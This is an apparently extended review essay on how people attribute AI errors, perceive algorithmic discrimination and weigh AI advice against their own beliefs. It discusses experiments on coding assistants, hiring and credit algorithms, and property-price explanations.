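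The best available figures come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the published article. It reports that, in the group given bad advice, advice-taking fell by 5.6% in the second task and by 9.4% in the third, when the advice was good again. Advice-taking was also 3.5% lower for each standard deviation increase in AI literacy. These figures are only a rough guide, because the summary gives no margins of error and does not specify whether they are percentage points on the weight-of-advice scale.

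If they are right, the mistake reduced the assistant's influence more on the next, sound suggestion than on the faulty one. This may be because participants learned the test results for the second task only after submitting their final code. Until then, they had reason to reject the bad suggestion only if they spotted something wrong with it, whereas by the third task everyone in that group had seen the assistant fail. The fall in influence therefore reflects recognition more in the second task and lost trust more in the third.

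Correspondence bias could help explain the lost trust. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World*, people who attribute behaviour to a stable cause expect the same behaviour in similar situations. A programmer who thinks the assistant is incompetent will expect another bad suggestion. But circumstances can be stable too. Copilot still had no access to the data file in the third task, so a programmer who correctly blamed the missing column names also had reason to be wary. Advice-taking alone therefore cannot show whether she blamed the model or the missing context. An experimenter could tell these apart by informing half of the participants, before the third task, that the assistant now had the column names. In that half, only people who had blamed the missing context should start following the advice again.

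The effect of AI literacy also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers had predicted that AI-literate people would take less of the bad advice and then return to good advice more readily, because they would understand what had gone wrong. They did take less of the bad advice, but general caution about AI would explain that. Leffrang's account of the results doesn't mention a readier return to good advice, which was the prediction that depended most on how people explained the mistake. Participants also differed in AI literacy before the experiment, so something associated with it may be responsible for the effect. The planned analysis adjusted for programming skill and attitudes to AI, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

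### What the programmers said

After the third task, participants were to explain in their own words why Copilot had performed as it did in the second, what they had expected of it, and how the second task had affected their use of advice in the third. The researchers planned to sort the answers into themes and compare people with high and low AI literacy.

According to OwnYourAI, people with higher AI literacy more often mentioned missing context. One wrote, "I think the AI didn't know the variable names." People with lower AI literacy more often blamed the model, for example for its "poor habits in learning", or could not explain the error. These answers are the most direct evidence that some users blame an AI system for errors that its circumstances caused.

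The participants' answers are harder to interpret than they look. Another answer counted in the summary as a sign of awareness was that performance had dropped because the code included columns that did not exist. This describes the fault but not its cause, since a participant could write it believing either that the model was careless or that it lacked the file. The participants had also seen the test results before they answered, so their answers do not show what they thought when they first read the suggestion.

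The researchers therefore measured attributions only afterwards and inferred their link to advice-taking. The working paper's wording is suitably cautious, stating only that correspondence bias "can explain" the differences.

Users of other systems sometimes blame the input without any prompting. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, people described their reactions to several kinds of error. They attributed the problem to human error, such as an unclear question, in about 12% of their reactions to factual mistakes. It is impossible to tell whether this share is too low without knowing how many of the questions really were unclear.

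### Robots, and advisers that work in pairs

*Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022) adapted the Castro study to compare human and robot speakers. Participants inferred the attitudes of both humans and robots from their speech, even when the speaker clearly had no choice about its content. The bias was stronger for robots, mainly because participants were more willing to hold unpopular behaviour against them. Participants were, however, more confident in their judgements of humans.

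This experiment measured attributions directly, so it is better evidence of the bias than the coding study. But it is less clear what it means for a robot to have an attitude. Edwards and Edwards point out that a robot's programming and operators determine what it says. Some participants may reasonably have taken "attitude" to mean whatever the designers had built in. Participants also did not have to spot a faulty recommendation. Still, the result suggests that people do not automatically make more allowance for circumstances when the speaker is a machine. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017) also supports this. Its participants rated seven possible causes of various actions, and found them equally plausible for a human and a robot in 46 of 58 comparisons.

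When several AI systems contribute to one result, users also have to work out which of them to blame. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using a naval battle game with 26 players. Each player divided five aircraft between attack and defence once a minute for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players could see the battle and the running scores throughout, but they learned the final result only after a series of decisions.

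The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did better when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack made less difference. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late without changing their defence. They were more likely to keep attacking early after a good game than after a bad one (p = 0.002).

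Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and misattributed responsibility between the two advisers. They inferred this from players' moves and scores, not from the questionnaires that asked players after each game when each adviser had been wrong. But they offer another plausible explanation, which is that players held back attacking aircraft as a reserve because they felt their defence was too weak. Those players would have identified the right problem but chosen a weak remedy, without blaming the attack adviser.

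The design of the game also made it easy to misjudge the advisers. Players had fully trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, where scores tended to be higher. Anyone who judged the advisers by scores alone could have preferred the poorly trained ones and blamed the better ones for lower scores caused by a stronger enemy. The paper does not report whether players trusted the poorly trained advisers more, which would have tested correspondence bias more directly than their choice of tactics did.

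### When blaming the system helps, and when it hurts

People who decide that an AI system is incompetent have a reason to check its recommendations, even if they are wrong about why it failed. If the recruiter whose system uses an out-of-date job description mistakenly thinks the system itself is bad, she may look more closely at the candidates it rejects and find suitable ones it should have kept.

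Blaming the system also leaves the old job description in place. Colleagues who use the system will keep getting recommendations for a job that no longer exists, and if the company buys a different system and gives it the same document, the fault will return. Explaining the fault correctly matters more for repairing a process than for rejecting a single recommendation. The recruiter can also make the opposite mistake and excuse a defective system because she assumes its data was incomplete. If she blames neither the system nor its input, she may blame the applicants for their low scores.

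Her distrust may then spread to good advice. Where most recommendations are sound, even a small general drop in trust affects many more good recommendations than bad ones. How much harm this does depends on how long the distrust lasts, and the evidence on that is mixed. The coding experiment covered only one task after the mistake. In an earlier experiment that Leffrang describes, 87 people made repeated forecasts with an algorithm's help. They showed no immediate aversion to the algorithm after bad advice, and relied on it more over time.

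People may still use a system's advice when they know it lacks some information. In another of Leffrang's experiments, 94 people received advice that left out a relevant variable. The omission did not reduce how much advice they took, and they gave the algorithm's advice more weight, apparently because they felt able to make up for what was missing. Ideally, a programmer whose assistant lacks the column names would respond in a similar way, keeping the useful part of the suggestion and correcting the rest.

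Correspondence bias can also make a system look better than it is. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot advised people whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. Each version of the robot gave everyone the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations, so people who used the same version got different results only because they made different decisions about when to follow it. Those who chose well still thought more highly of the robot. In the first experiment, people who got 10 percentage points more of their decisions right rated its benevolence about 0.3 points higher and its integrity about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. Its ability ratings showed no clear effect, but only 78 people completed them.

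These trait ratings are direct measurements, and the analysis controlled for how often people had followed the robot. But people who understood the robot's messages better could still have both chosen well and liked it more. If people's results did shape their ratings, a user who happens to avoid a system's mistakes will credit the system for her own good decisions, and may check it less next time.

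## Do people take an algorithm's unequal treatment for a real difference between groups?

Some people probably do, but there is more evidence that people see less prejudice or bias in an unequal outcome when an algorithm produced it. Only a few of the several teams that found this also tested whether people believed the disadvantaged group really was different. Their results range from a clear effect to no detectable effect.

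### From a gap in scores to a belief about people

Suppose a recruiter notices that a screening system gives women lower scores than men. She believes software applies the same rule to everyone, so she rules out unfair treatment and concludes that the women were weaker candidates.

This doesn't follow, even if the system applies one rule to everyone. For example, a rule that deducts points for employment gaps lowers women's average score if women have more of these gaps. The recruiter may also be wrong that there is one rule for everyone, because a system trained on past hiring decisions can learn to treat women differently.

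How far she should move towards her conclusion depends on how likely she thinks the evaluator is to be biased. Say that she starts with a 20% estimate that the groups really differ, and that a real difference would always produce a gap in scores. If she thinks a human evaluator would produce a gap half the time without any real difference, then seeing one should raise her estimate to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

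If she thinks an algorithm would do so only 10% of the time, the same gap should raise it to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%.

Both calculations are sound, so any mistake is in the 10% figure. A researcher would have to know how often such systems discriminate compared with people to show that she is wrong to trust the algorithm more.

Some people believe that algorithms are less biased than humans. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues analysed a 2017 survey for an early draft of *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the survey, 2,090 Americans read about a computer program that would score and rank job applicants without human involvement. Three-quarters would not want to apply for a job that used it, but fewer than 2% of these people mentioned concerns about fairness or bias. Among those who would apply, 43% said the program would be fairer or less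 biased. *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) tested the same belief in seven studies, which Bigman and colleagues cite as evidence that people see algorithms as more impartial than human decision-makers.

The recruiter's conclusion resembles correspondence bias directed at the candidates instead of the system. She attributes the low scores to the women's lasting qualities and makes too little allowance for the rule that produced them. The match is loose, however, because the students wrote their own essays about Castro, whereas the system produced the candidates' scores. The recruiter also considered unfair treatment and dismissed it because of what she believes about software, so she did not simply overlook the circumstances. If people blame applicants for an algorithm's scores, the cause could therefore be a mistaken belief about algorithms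 rather than a general habit of explaining outcomes by character.

### Do people end up believing the stereotype?

In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people were less likely to see a decision as biased when it came from an algorithm than from a human, even when both produced the same kind of gender or racial disparity. Their explanation is that people, like the recruiter, think algorithms ignore individual characteristics and apply rules blindly. Members of stigmatised groups showed the same pattern. Seeing less bias also led people to endorse the stereotypes that fuel discrimination and made them less willing to act against the outcome.

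This is the most direct evidence that people take an algorithm's unequal treatment for a real difference. The evidence from Bigman and colleagues is weaker, because two of their three tests offer limited support and the last found no effect.

In the first study, 216 people read about a married couple who shared their assets equally and applied for the same credit card. The husband got a limit of $10,000 and the wife $500, and an audit suggested that the evaluator systematically favoured men. Half of the participants were told the evaluator was an algorithm, and the rest were told it was an employee called Jonathan Miller. Participants explained the decision in their own words, and two coders rated each explanation from 1 (clearly just statistics) to 5 (clearly sexist). The average was 3.55 for the algorithm and 4.35 for Miller.

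One person who had read about the algorithm wrote, "The male is more likely to be earning more." The story hadn't mentioned the couple's earnings, so this participant had assumed a difference between the spouses that would justify the decision. But on average, explanations of the algorithm's decision still leaned towards blaming sexism. The coders also gave the middle score both to unclear answers and to those that blamed neither sexism nor statistics, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean that more people saw a real difference between men and women.

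Another experiment in Bigman and colleagues' draft measured stereotypes directly. In it, 481 people read that either an algorithm or an employee gave US citizens twice the credit limit of Central American immigrants with the same age, job and salary. They then rated statements such as "it can take time for immigrants to learn financial responsibility". Average agreement on a five-point scale was 3.02 after discrimination by the algorithm and 2.84 after discrimination by the employee (p = 0.054). The difference is small and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Someone could also agree with such mild statements without thinking that the immigrants deserved half the credit. The published article does not include this experiment among its eight main studies.

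The third test, in the published article, found no clear difference. Participants read about a company whose screening disadvantaged women, then rated their agreement with the statement that men are statistically better at maths. Average agreement was 19.8 out of 100 when an algorithm had done the screening and 19.7 when a person had. About 445 people answered, so the true difference could be nearly 5 points in either direction. An effect as small as the one in the credit experiment is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely. Most participants rejected the statement, and the result might have been different for a stereotype that people are less embarrassed to endorse.

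### Less outrage does not mean less recognition

Most of the eight studies concern how angry people are about discrimination, not whether they notice it. Bigman and colleagues based their stories on a recruiting tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped. The tool marked down résumés containing terms such as "women's chess club captain". In the main version of the story, an audit finds that a technology company hires almost no women because its first-stage screener systematically rates them lower than men. The screener is either a self-learning algorithm or a human-resources specialist.

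The table shows average ratings out of 100 from four of the studies.

| What participants rated | Number of people | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener discriminated against women | 230 | 80 | 89 |
| The screener was motivated by prejudice | 230 | 54 | 72 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 770 | 61 | 73 |
| The hiring process was fair | 454 | 18 | 20 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination | 225 | 49 | 67 |

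All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in fairness.

The first row is the closest measure of recognition. People were somewhat less ready to say that the algorithm had discriminated, but their average rating was still 80. They didn't have to detect the pattern themselves, because the story included the audit's findings. A recruiter with a pile of scored résumés has no such audit, so these ratings are little evidence of whether she would notice the pattern. They do suggest that she would usually call it discrimination if someone showed it to her, whether or not it made her angry.

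Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than by a person's because they see less prejudice in the algorithm. In the study of outrage, the difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how prejudiced each participant thought the screener was. This result relies on a correlation between two ratings, so the researchers also tried to change how prejudiced an algorithm seemed.

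In the first attempt, 783 people read one of four stories about discrimination at Amazon. Average outrage on a seven-point scale was 5.85 for a human, 5.83 for an algorithm from a company known for treating women badly, and 4.96 for an algorithm from a company run by women with equal pay. This supports the explanation, although reading about a sexist company could make people angry whatever they thought of its software.

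The second attempt is harder to reconcile with it. Among 737 people, those who read that the algorithm formed tastes and opinions like a human rated its prejudice at 60 out of 100, compared with 46 among those who read that it was a tool. But both groups rated their outrage at 52. The researchers suggest that a human-like description also makes people more forgiving, which would cancel out the extra anger.

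Of two companies that did unusually well on gender equality, participants also rated the one that had used an algorithm less positively (42 against 51). People have less reason to admire or condemn a machine if they think it has no motives. They can think this and still believe that the women were good candidates whom the algorithm treated unfairly by accident, so weak outrage is poor evidence that anyone blamed the applicants.

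The 225 participants, all men, read that the lawsuit required proof of discriminatory intent. Their lower liability ratings may therefore reflect that legal standard rather than bias.

People who read stories about discrimination are fairly consistently less outraged when an algorithm is responsible than when a human is. This difference appeared in further experiments on race, age and gender, although it was small in a sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the UK population. It also appeared among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, and was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. There was no detectable difference in what these employees wanted done about the discrimination. They were about as likely to want the algorithm replaced as the human fired, and about as likely to want an internal audit in either case.

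### When people judge the algorithm more harshly

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, found that people judged assessments more harshly when they were attributed to an algorithm. They showed 179 people ten loan applicants, five men and five women, with a prediction of whether each would repay. The predictions supposedly came from either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid and rated how fair the prediction was.

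Eight of the ten applicants, four men and four women, repaid. In the unbiased version, the predictor wrongly predicted that two of these men and two of these women would default. In the biased version, it was wrong about all four women and none of the men. The two versions differed only in how their four mistakes were split between men and women.

Participants judged the model less fair than the analyst, though both made identical predictions. The gap appeared after they saw just one wrong prediction, and it was wider when the mistakes were biased against women. They judged a biased analyst about as favourably as an unbiased model.

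The groups were not well matched by gender, with women making up 57% of those who saw the model and 35% of those who saw the analyst. In the large UK sample, women were more outraged than men by discrimination against women, so this imbalance may have contributed to the wider gap in the biased version. It would less easily explain why people also rated the unbiased model lower.

A difference between loans and jobs is unlikely to explain the conflict with Bigman and colleagues, whose credit-card experiments found that people perceived less prejudice in an algorithm. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes a similar result for shopping. Consumers often feel exploited when companies charge different prices by age or gender, but they are more tolerant if they know an algorithm set the price.

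The wording of the questions explains more of the difference between these results. Mok and colleagues asked about fairness, while Bigman and colleagues asked mainly about prejudice and outrage. When the latter did ask about fairness, they found no significant difference, which fits the loan experiment much better. But people do not always judge an algorithm's motives more favourably than a human's. In four studies with 1,252 people, reported in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), participants thought an algorithm was *more* motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both papers and both asked about motives, so wording cannot fully explain the difference.

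People are probably also less likely to take unequal treatment for a real difference when the algorithm's mistake is obvious. A recruiter who sees only a gap in scores can assume that the women were weaker. In the loan experiment, participants saw that the algorithm gave a woman about a 5% chance of repaying, then learned that she had repaid. They could no longer explain the prediction by assuming she was a bad risk, so they stopped presuming that the algorithm was right.

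That would put the model level with the analyst, but not below. The remaining gap may come from a general dislike of letting algorithms make such decisions, which Bigman and colleagues also found. Before they mentioned any discrimination, average outrage at the company was 24 out of 100 if it used an algorithm and 11 if it used a person. Afterwards the figures were 65 and 60, no longer a significant difference. Outrage therefore rose by 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the person. The smaller rise shows some leniency towards the algorithm, which the final ratings alone would not reveal.

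People may therefore start out with a lower opinion of an algorithm than of a person, but still judge it less harshly for discriminating. To test this explanation, researchers could show all participants the same biased loan predictions, attribute them to either a model or an analyst, and tell only half the participants which borrowers had repaid. If the explanation is right, people should favour the model only when they don't know who repaid.

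The result also depends on which human the algorithm is compared with. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* reports that participants saw more bias in decisions attributed to an algorithm than in decisions attributed to themselves, and were more likely to correct the algorithm's. A recruiter might trust an algorithm over an unknown colleague but not over her own judgement.

### The observer's own group

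Whether people see a disparity as discrimination depends partly on whom it harms. Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, asked 604 Americans to think of a friend of another race but the same gender and age, with similar education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which they and the friend used the same automated system and one of them got a worse result. In one scenario, a banking website charged one of them a higher interest rate. In another, only one of them got a job offer after using an automated interview program, although both had interviewed equally well.

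The 162 participants of colour trusted the systems less and thought them less fair when they themselves got the worse result than when the friend did. The 442 White participants showed the reverse, rating the systems as fairer when they themselves got the worse result.

Simple self-interest cannot explain the White participants' answers. The scenarios described unequal results for people of different races without saying that race was the cause, so participants had to infer the cause themselves. White participants may have attributed their own bad result to chance or some detail of their application, but a friend's to racial discrimination. People of colour, who have more experience of discrimination, had more reason to suspect it when they got the bad result themselves. The experiment had no human decision-makers for comparison, so it cannot show whether either group was more lenient towards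 algorithms than towards people.

Members of the disadvantaged group sometimes show that leniency too. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found it among members of stigmatised groups. In Bigman and colleagues' UK sample, men's outrage at discrimination against women averaged 5.62 out of 7 when an algorithm discriminated and 6.06 when a human did. Women's outrage averaged 6.23 and 6.39, a smaller gap that was just short of statistical significance.

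Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, suggest that how disadvantaged groups respond depends on how the algorithm seems to have reached its result. They combined existing data with four experiments on racial minorities, women and older adults. People responded more negatively to a company when its algorithm seemed to sort them into social categories as a human would. They saw such sorting in algorithms that relied on unrepresentative training data or on proxy features such as postcodes, but not in those that used factual historical statistics about their group.

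The exception for statistics fits the recruiter's inference. A factual statistic about a group can seem to show a real difference, even when past discrimination produced it, and so make unequal treatment seem justified. However, the researchers measured how people felt about the company, and someone could resent it less while still thinking its decision was discriminatory. Participants also learned how the algorithm worked, which rejected applicants seldom do.

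If people misread disparities because they assume that algorithms are neutral, telling them where the bias comes from should help. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* by asking 716 people to judge a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Some participants first read about systemic injustice in past hiring. Separately, some were told that algorithms learn from past human decisions and can perpetuate the biases in them.

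Explaining how algorithms learn had little or no effect, whether or not participants also received the information about injustice. This may be because participants in every condition already thought the algorithm largely unfair, so their judgments had less room to improve than they would if people had to interpret a disparity themselves.

The information about injustice made White participants more negative about the algorithm, whereas participants from racial minorities came to trust it more and think it fairer. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human bias made the algorithm look objective by comparison. *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, from the University of Exeter, similarly reports that people viewed AI more favourably after thinking about the limits of human decisions. But the minority participants in the hiring study belonged to several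 groups, and the algorithm discriminated only against Black applicants, so some of those who became more positive were not in the group it harmed.

People's existing beliefs about injustice predicted their judgements better. Those who believed more strongly in systemic injustice thought the algorithm more unfair and trusted it less. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* found that people also disagreed about "affirmative" algorithms, which favour marginalised groups. Liberals and racial minorities rated these as positively as fair algorithms, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as negatively as discriminatory ones. This was partly because people had different beliefs about who, if anyone, was marginalised.

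## Do users accept a faulty recommendation because it fits their beliefs?

Some users probably do, mainly when they are confident in the belief. Property experts gave an AI's explanations more weight when these matched their beliefs, but the difference was clear only for beliefs they felt sure of. There is less evidence that people follow biased advice because it matches a stereotype. An experiment with Dutch citizens found this effect, but a repeat with civil servants did not. Most of the experiments varied only whether the advice agreed with people and didn't plant a fault, so they are better evidence of how beliefs affect the use of advice than of whether people catch mistakes.

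### Searching, interpreting and updating

Confirmation bias can affect a decision at several points. Suppose a recruiter believes that people who change careers make poor accountants, and an AI system gives a former teacher a low score. She might read his résumé only for weaknesses that would justify the score (biased search). She might take a six-month contract as a sign that he gives up easily, though she would have assumed another candidate's was a temporary job (biased interpretation). Or she might read the résumé fairly but let the low score strengthen her belief more than a high score would have weakened it (biased updating).

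A biased search harms recognition most directly, because the recruiter may never see the line that shows the score is wrong. But most of the evidence is about updating, because researchers can measure it just by asking for an opinion before and after the advice. To measure biased search, they have to track what people look at or think about.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 1998 review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson to list four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias: a firm commitment to the belief, ambiguous evidence, a source that seems credible, and a personal wish to reach a particular conclusion. A recruiter who trusts the AI and has already told her manager that career changers don't work out could meet all four.

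### When it is reasonable to doubt surprising advice

A recruiter who rejects a recommendation because it surprises her is not necessarily biased. Say she is 90% sure that a candidate is unsuitable, and knows that the AI is right 80% of the time, for suitable and unsuitable candidates alike. The AI recommends him. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, her confidence that he is unsuitable should fall to

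(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

She should take the advice seriously and still turn him down. If the AI had agreed with her, her confidence should have risen to

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 97%.

These changes are the same size in terms of odds, although they look unequal. She starts at 9 to 1. Agreement multiplies the odds by four, to 36 to 1, and disagreement divides them by four, to 2.25 to 1. She would be biased if agreement and disagreement changed her odds by different factors. For example, if she still multiplied the odds by four when the AI agreed, but lowered her confidence only to 85% when it disagreed, she would be dividing the odds by only about 1.6.

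A user's decisions alone could not reveal a bias towards advice that fits her beliefs. With or without the bias, she accepts the AI's advice when it matches her view and rejects it when it doesn't.

Even an unbiased user will miss faulty recommendations that fit her beliefs. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. If she is right in 18 of those 20 cases, the AI contradicts her in those 18 and makes the same mistake as she does in the other two. She has good reason to question the recommendations that contradict her, but little reason to question the two that match her own mistakes.

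A recruiter will miss more faulty recommendations if the AI learned from the decisions of recruiters who think like her. Suppose she is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and the AI repeats five of those mistakes but is still right 80% of the time overall. When the AI agrees with her, her confidence should rise only to about 94%. A recruiter who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will be too confident, even if she gives agreement and disagreement equal weight.

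The calculation also assumes that she knows how reliable the AI is. Suppose instead that she thinks the AI is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or no better than a coin toss. If it contradicts a belief she holds with 90% confidence, the probability she gives to its being good should fall from 50% to 26%, whereas agreement should raise it to 62%. She would be right to give its later advice less weight after a disagreement. Over a series of recommendations, a reasonable person can therefore discount the ones that conflict with her beliefs.

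### What people learn from an AI's explanations

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on belief updating, from two experiments that tested feature-based explanations. Neither experiment contained planted faults.

In the first study, 607 laypeople played an investment game. In each round, an investor had 10 units of money and could keep them or lend them to a borrower. If the borrower repaid, the investor ended up with 20 units; otherwise, the investor got nothing. Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, such as competitiveness and patience. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

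Participants first made ten investment decisions on their own, then 20 with an AI's predictions, and finally ten more on their own about the same borrowers as at the start. In the middle stage, one group saw only the predictions, and the other also saw a coloured bar showing how each of the borrower's traits had affected the prediction. Participants learned how their decisions had turned out only at the end. Bauer and colleagues inferred what participants believed about each trait from how strongly it predicted whether they invested, rather than asking them.

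At first, participants relied most on how agreeable the borrower was, a trait the AI's explanations gave almost no weight. The explanations gave the most weight to competitiveness, which counted against a borrower, and patience, which counted in favour. Participants already leaned the same way on both. While they could see the explanations, they moved towards the AI's weights for all three traits. After the explanations were removed, they still relied on competitiveness about 149% more than at the start and on patience about 59% more, but they went back to relying on agreeableness. Predictions without explanations had no detectable lasting effect.

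People kept the lessons from the explanations that competitiveness and patience mattered, which agreed with their beliefs, and dropped the lesson that agreeableness did not matter, which disagreed with them. This looks like confirmation bias, but people may also find it easier to remember that something matters than that it doesn't.

The strengthened belief made people's decisions worse. About 77% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, almost the same as the 80% of other borrowers who did. Yet in the last stage, people who had seen explanations invested in only 45% of the most competitive borrowers, while people who had seen only predictions invested in 55%.

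Some of the harm came from people rejecting good advice. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people overruled it 47% of the time with explanations and 21% of the time without them. A recruiter who already distrusts employment gaps could make the same mistake. If an AI correctly recommends a candidate but displays his employment gap as a point against him, she may focus on the gap and reject him.

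### Experts and their confident beliefs

The second experiment directly measured the beliefs of 153 people from the German property industry, who had almost 14 years' experience on average. They estimated prices per square metre for flats that differed in only three features: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether there was a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and after the main task, they used a slider for each feature to show how many euros they thought it added or took away, and rated how confident they were.

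In between, they priced eight flats with no AI, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and an explanation of each feature's contribution in euros. The experts' beliefs shifted by an average of €299 with explained predictions and €165 with unexplained ones, which was about the same as the €166 shift with no AI.

Bauer and colleagues then compared explanations that agreed with an expert's earlier belief about a feature with those that conflicted with it. They counted an explanation as agreeing if it had the same sign as the belief, for example if the expert thought a balcony raised the price and the explanation also showed a positive effect. The table shows how much higher an expert's later belief was for each extra €100 in the explanation, given the same earlier belief.

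| Expert's confidence in the earlier belief | Explanation conflicted | Explanation agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | €30 | €47 |
| Low | €34 | €45 |
| High | €15 | €45 |

The difference is statistically significant overall and for high confidence, but not for low confidence. Confident and unconfident experts responded almost identically to explanations that agreed with them, but confident experts changed their judgments less when an explanation conflicted with their belief.

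Having the same sign is a crude test of agreement, because an expert who thinks a balcony adds €50 counts as agreeing with an AI that estimates €600. The main results held under a stricter definition that also considered the size of the gap.

Bauer and colleagues argue that someone following Bayes' rule would give agreeing and conflicting explanations the same weight, which is correct if she knows how reliable the AI is. These experts never saw the true prices, so they could judge the AI only by their own knowledge. If an expert is certain that balconies raise prices, an AI that repeatedly shows them lowering prices gives her some reason to trust it less, and that reason is stronger the more certain she is. Part of the asymmetry could therefore be sensible caution. Researchers could test how much by telling the experts how accurate the AI is, or by showing them the true prices as they go.

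The changed beliefs also affected a decision the experts made without AI. At the end, each expert priced a flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had shown a high share of Green voters adding about €650 to the price and a low share subtracting about €610. The table shows the average estimates for Chemnitz.

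| District in Chemnitz | No AI earlier | Unexplained AI earlier | Explained AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low share of Green voters | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High share of Green voters | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

The experts who had seen explanations apparently applied a pattern from two rich western cities to a place where they had no evidence for it. Most of the effect came from those who had changed their minds most about Green voters. Its size is uncertain because each average is based on a small part of the 153 experts, and the result for the high share was significant only at the 10% level. The estimates did not become detectably less accurate.

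Bauer and colleagues worry that the same could happen in hiring. If an AI's explanation shows that it counts being female against an applicant, recruiters who already think women are less productive might become more confident in that belief and apply it to other jobs. This is an extrapolation, since neither experiment had participants judge people by sex or race and then measured discrimination. The experiments do support the first step of the argument, that people learn more readily from an AI that agrees with them.

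### Following advice that matches a stereotype

Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice more often when it matches a stereotype or prior belief. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for it in three Dutch experiments. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it.

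In the first experiment, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment found the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this effect was about the same whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. If the effect is real, advice from either source can activate the prejudice, and replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not remove it.

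The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may differ from other citizens in other ways, and the earlier result may have been due to chance. Running the experiment on citizens and civil servants at the same time would help separate these explanations.

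Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach looked for the same effect in their hiring experiment, where a supposed algorithm marked down Turkish applicants for half of the participants. They measured attitudes to Turkish people on three scales and correlated each with how much people corrected the scores for each of two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and it was weak (0.16). The researchers take it to mean that people with warmer feelings towards Turkish people corrected the scores for the manager's job more.

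Even this result is doubtful as evidence of selective adherence. With six tests at the 5% level, there is roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false positive. The measure also did not distinguish upward from downward corrections, so someone who lowered a Turkish applicant's score further would seem to be resisting the algorithm. The reported p-value (0.012) is consistent with a calculation that included all 260 participants, half of whom had used an algorithm with no bias against Turkish applicants.

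The study has slightly better evidence that prejudice affects whether people notice a bias. Participants with more negative attitudes were less likely to report that the algorithm had favoured Germans. But this analysis also seems to include participants for whom reporting a bias would have been a false alarm. Less prejudiced people may therefore have had a lower threshold for reporting bias, without being any better at telling a biased algorithm from a fair one. The statistical model based on these attitudes classified 73.5% of participants correctly, which is no better than guessing that nobody had reported a bias.

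### Deference or preconception?

In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people followed severely biased recommendations almost as often when these contradicted stereotypes about race and status as when they matched them. This is close to what we would expect if people simply deferred to the AI. If preconceptions decided everything, recommendations that contradicted a stereotype would have had no effect.

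In that experiment, deference explains more than preconceptions do. But people's preconceptions may have been too weak to matter. The candidates from the two groups had similar qualifications, so a stereotype might have raised someone's confidence that one of them was better from 50% to 55%. If that person thought the AI was right 80% of the time, it would be rational to follow its recommendation whichever candidate it chose. Participants in other experiments had more reason to resist, because the property experts knew their market and the Dutch participants had other evidence that contradicted the prediction.

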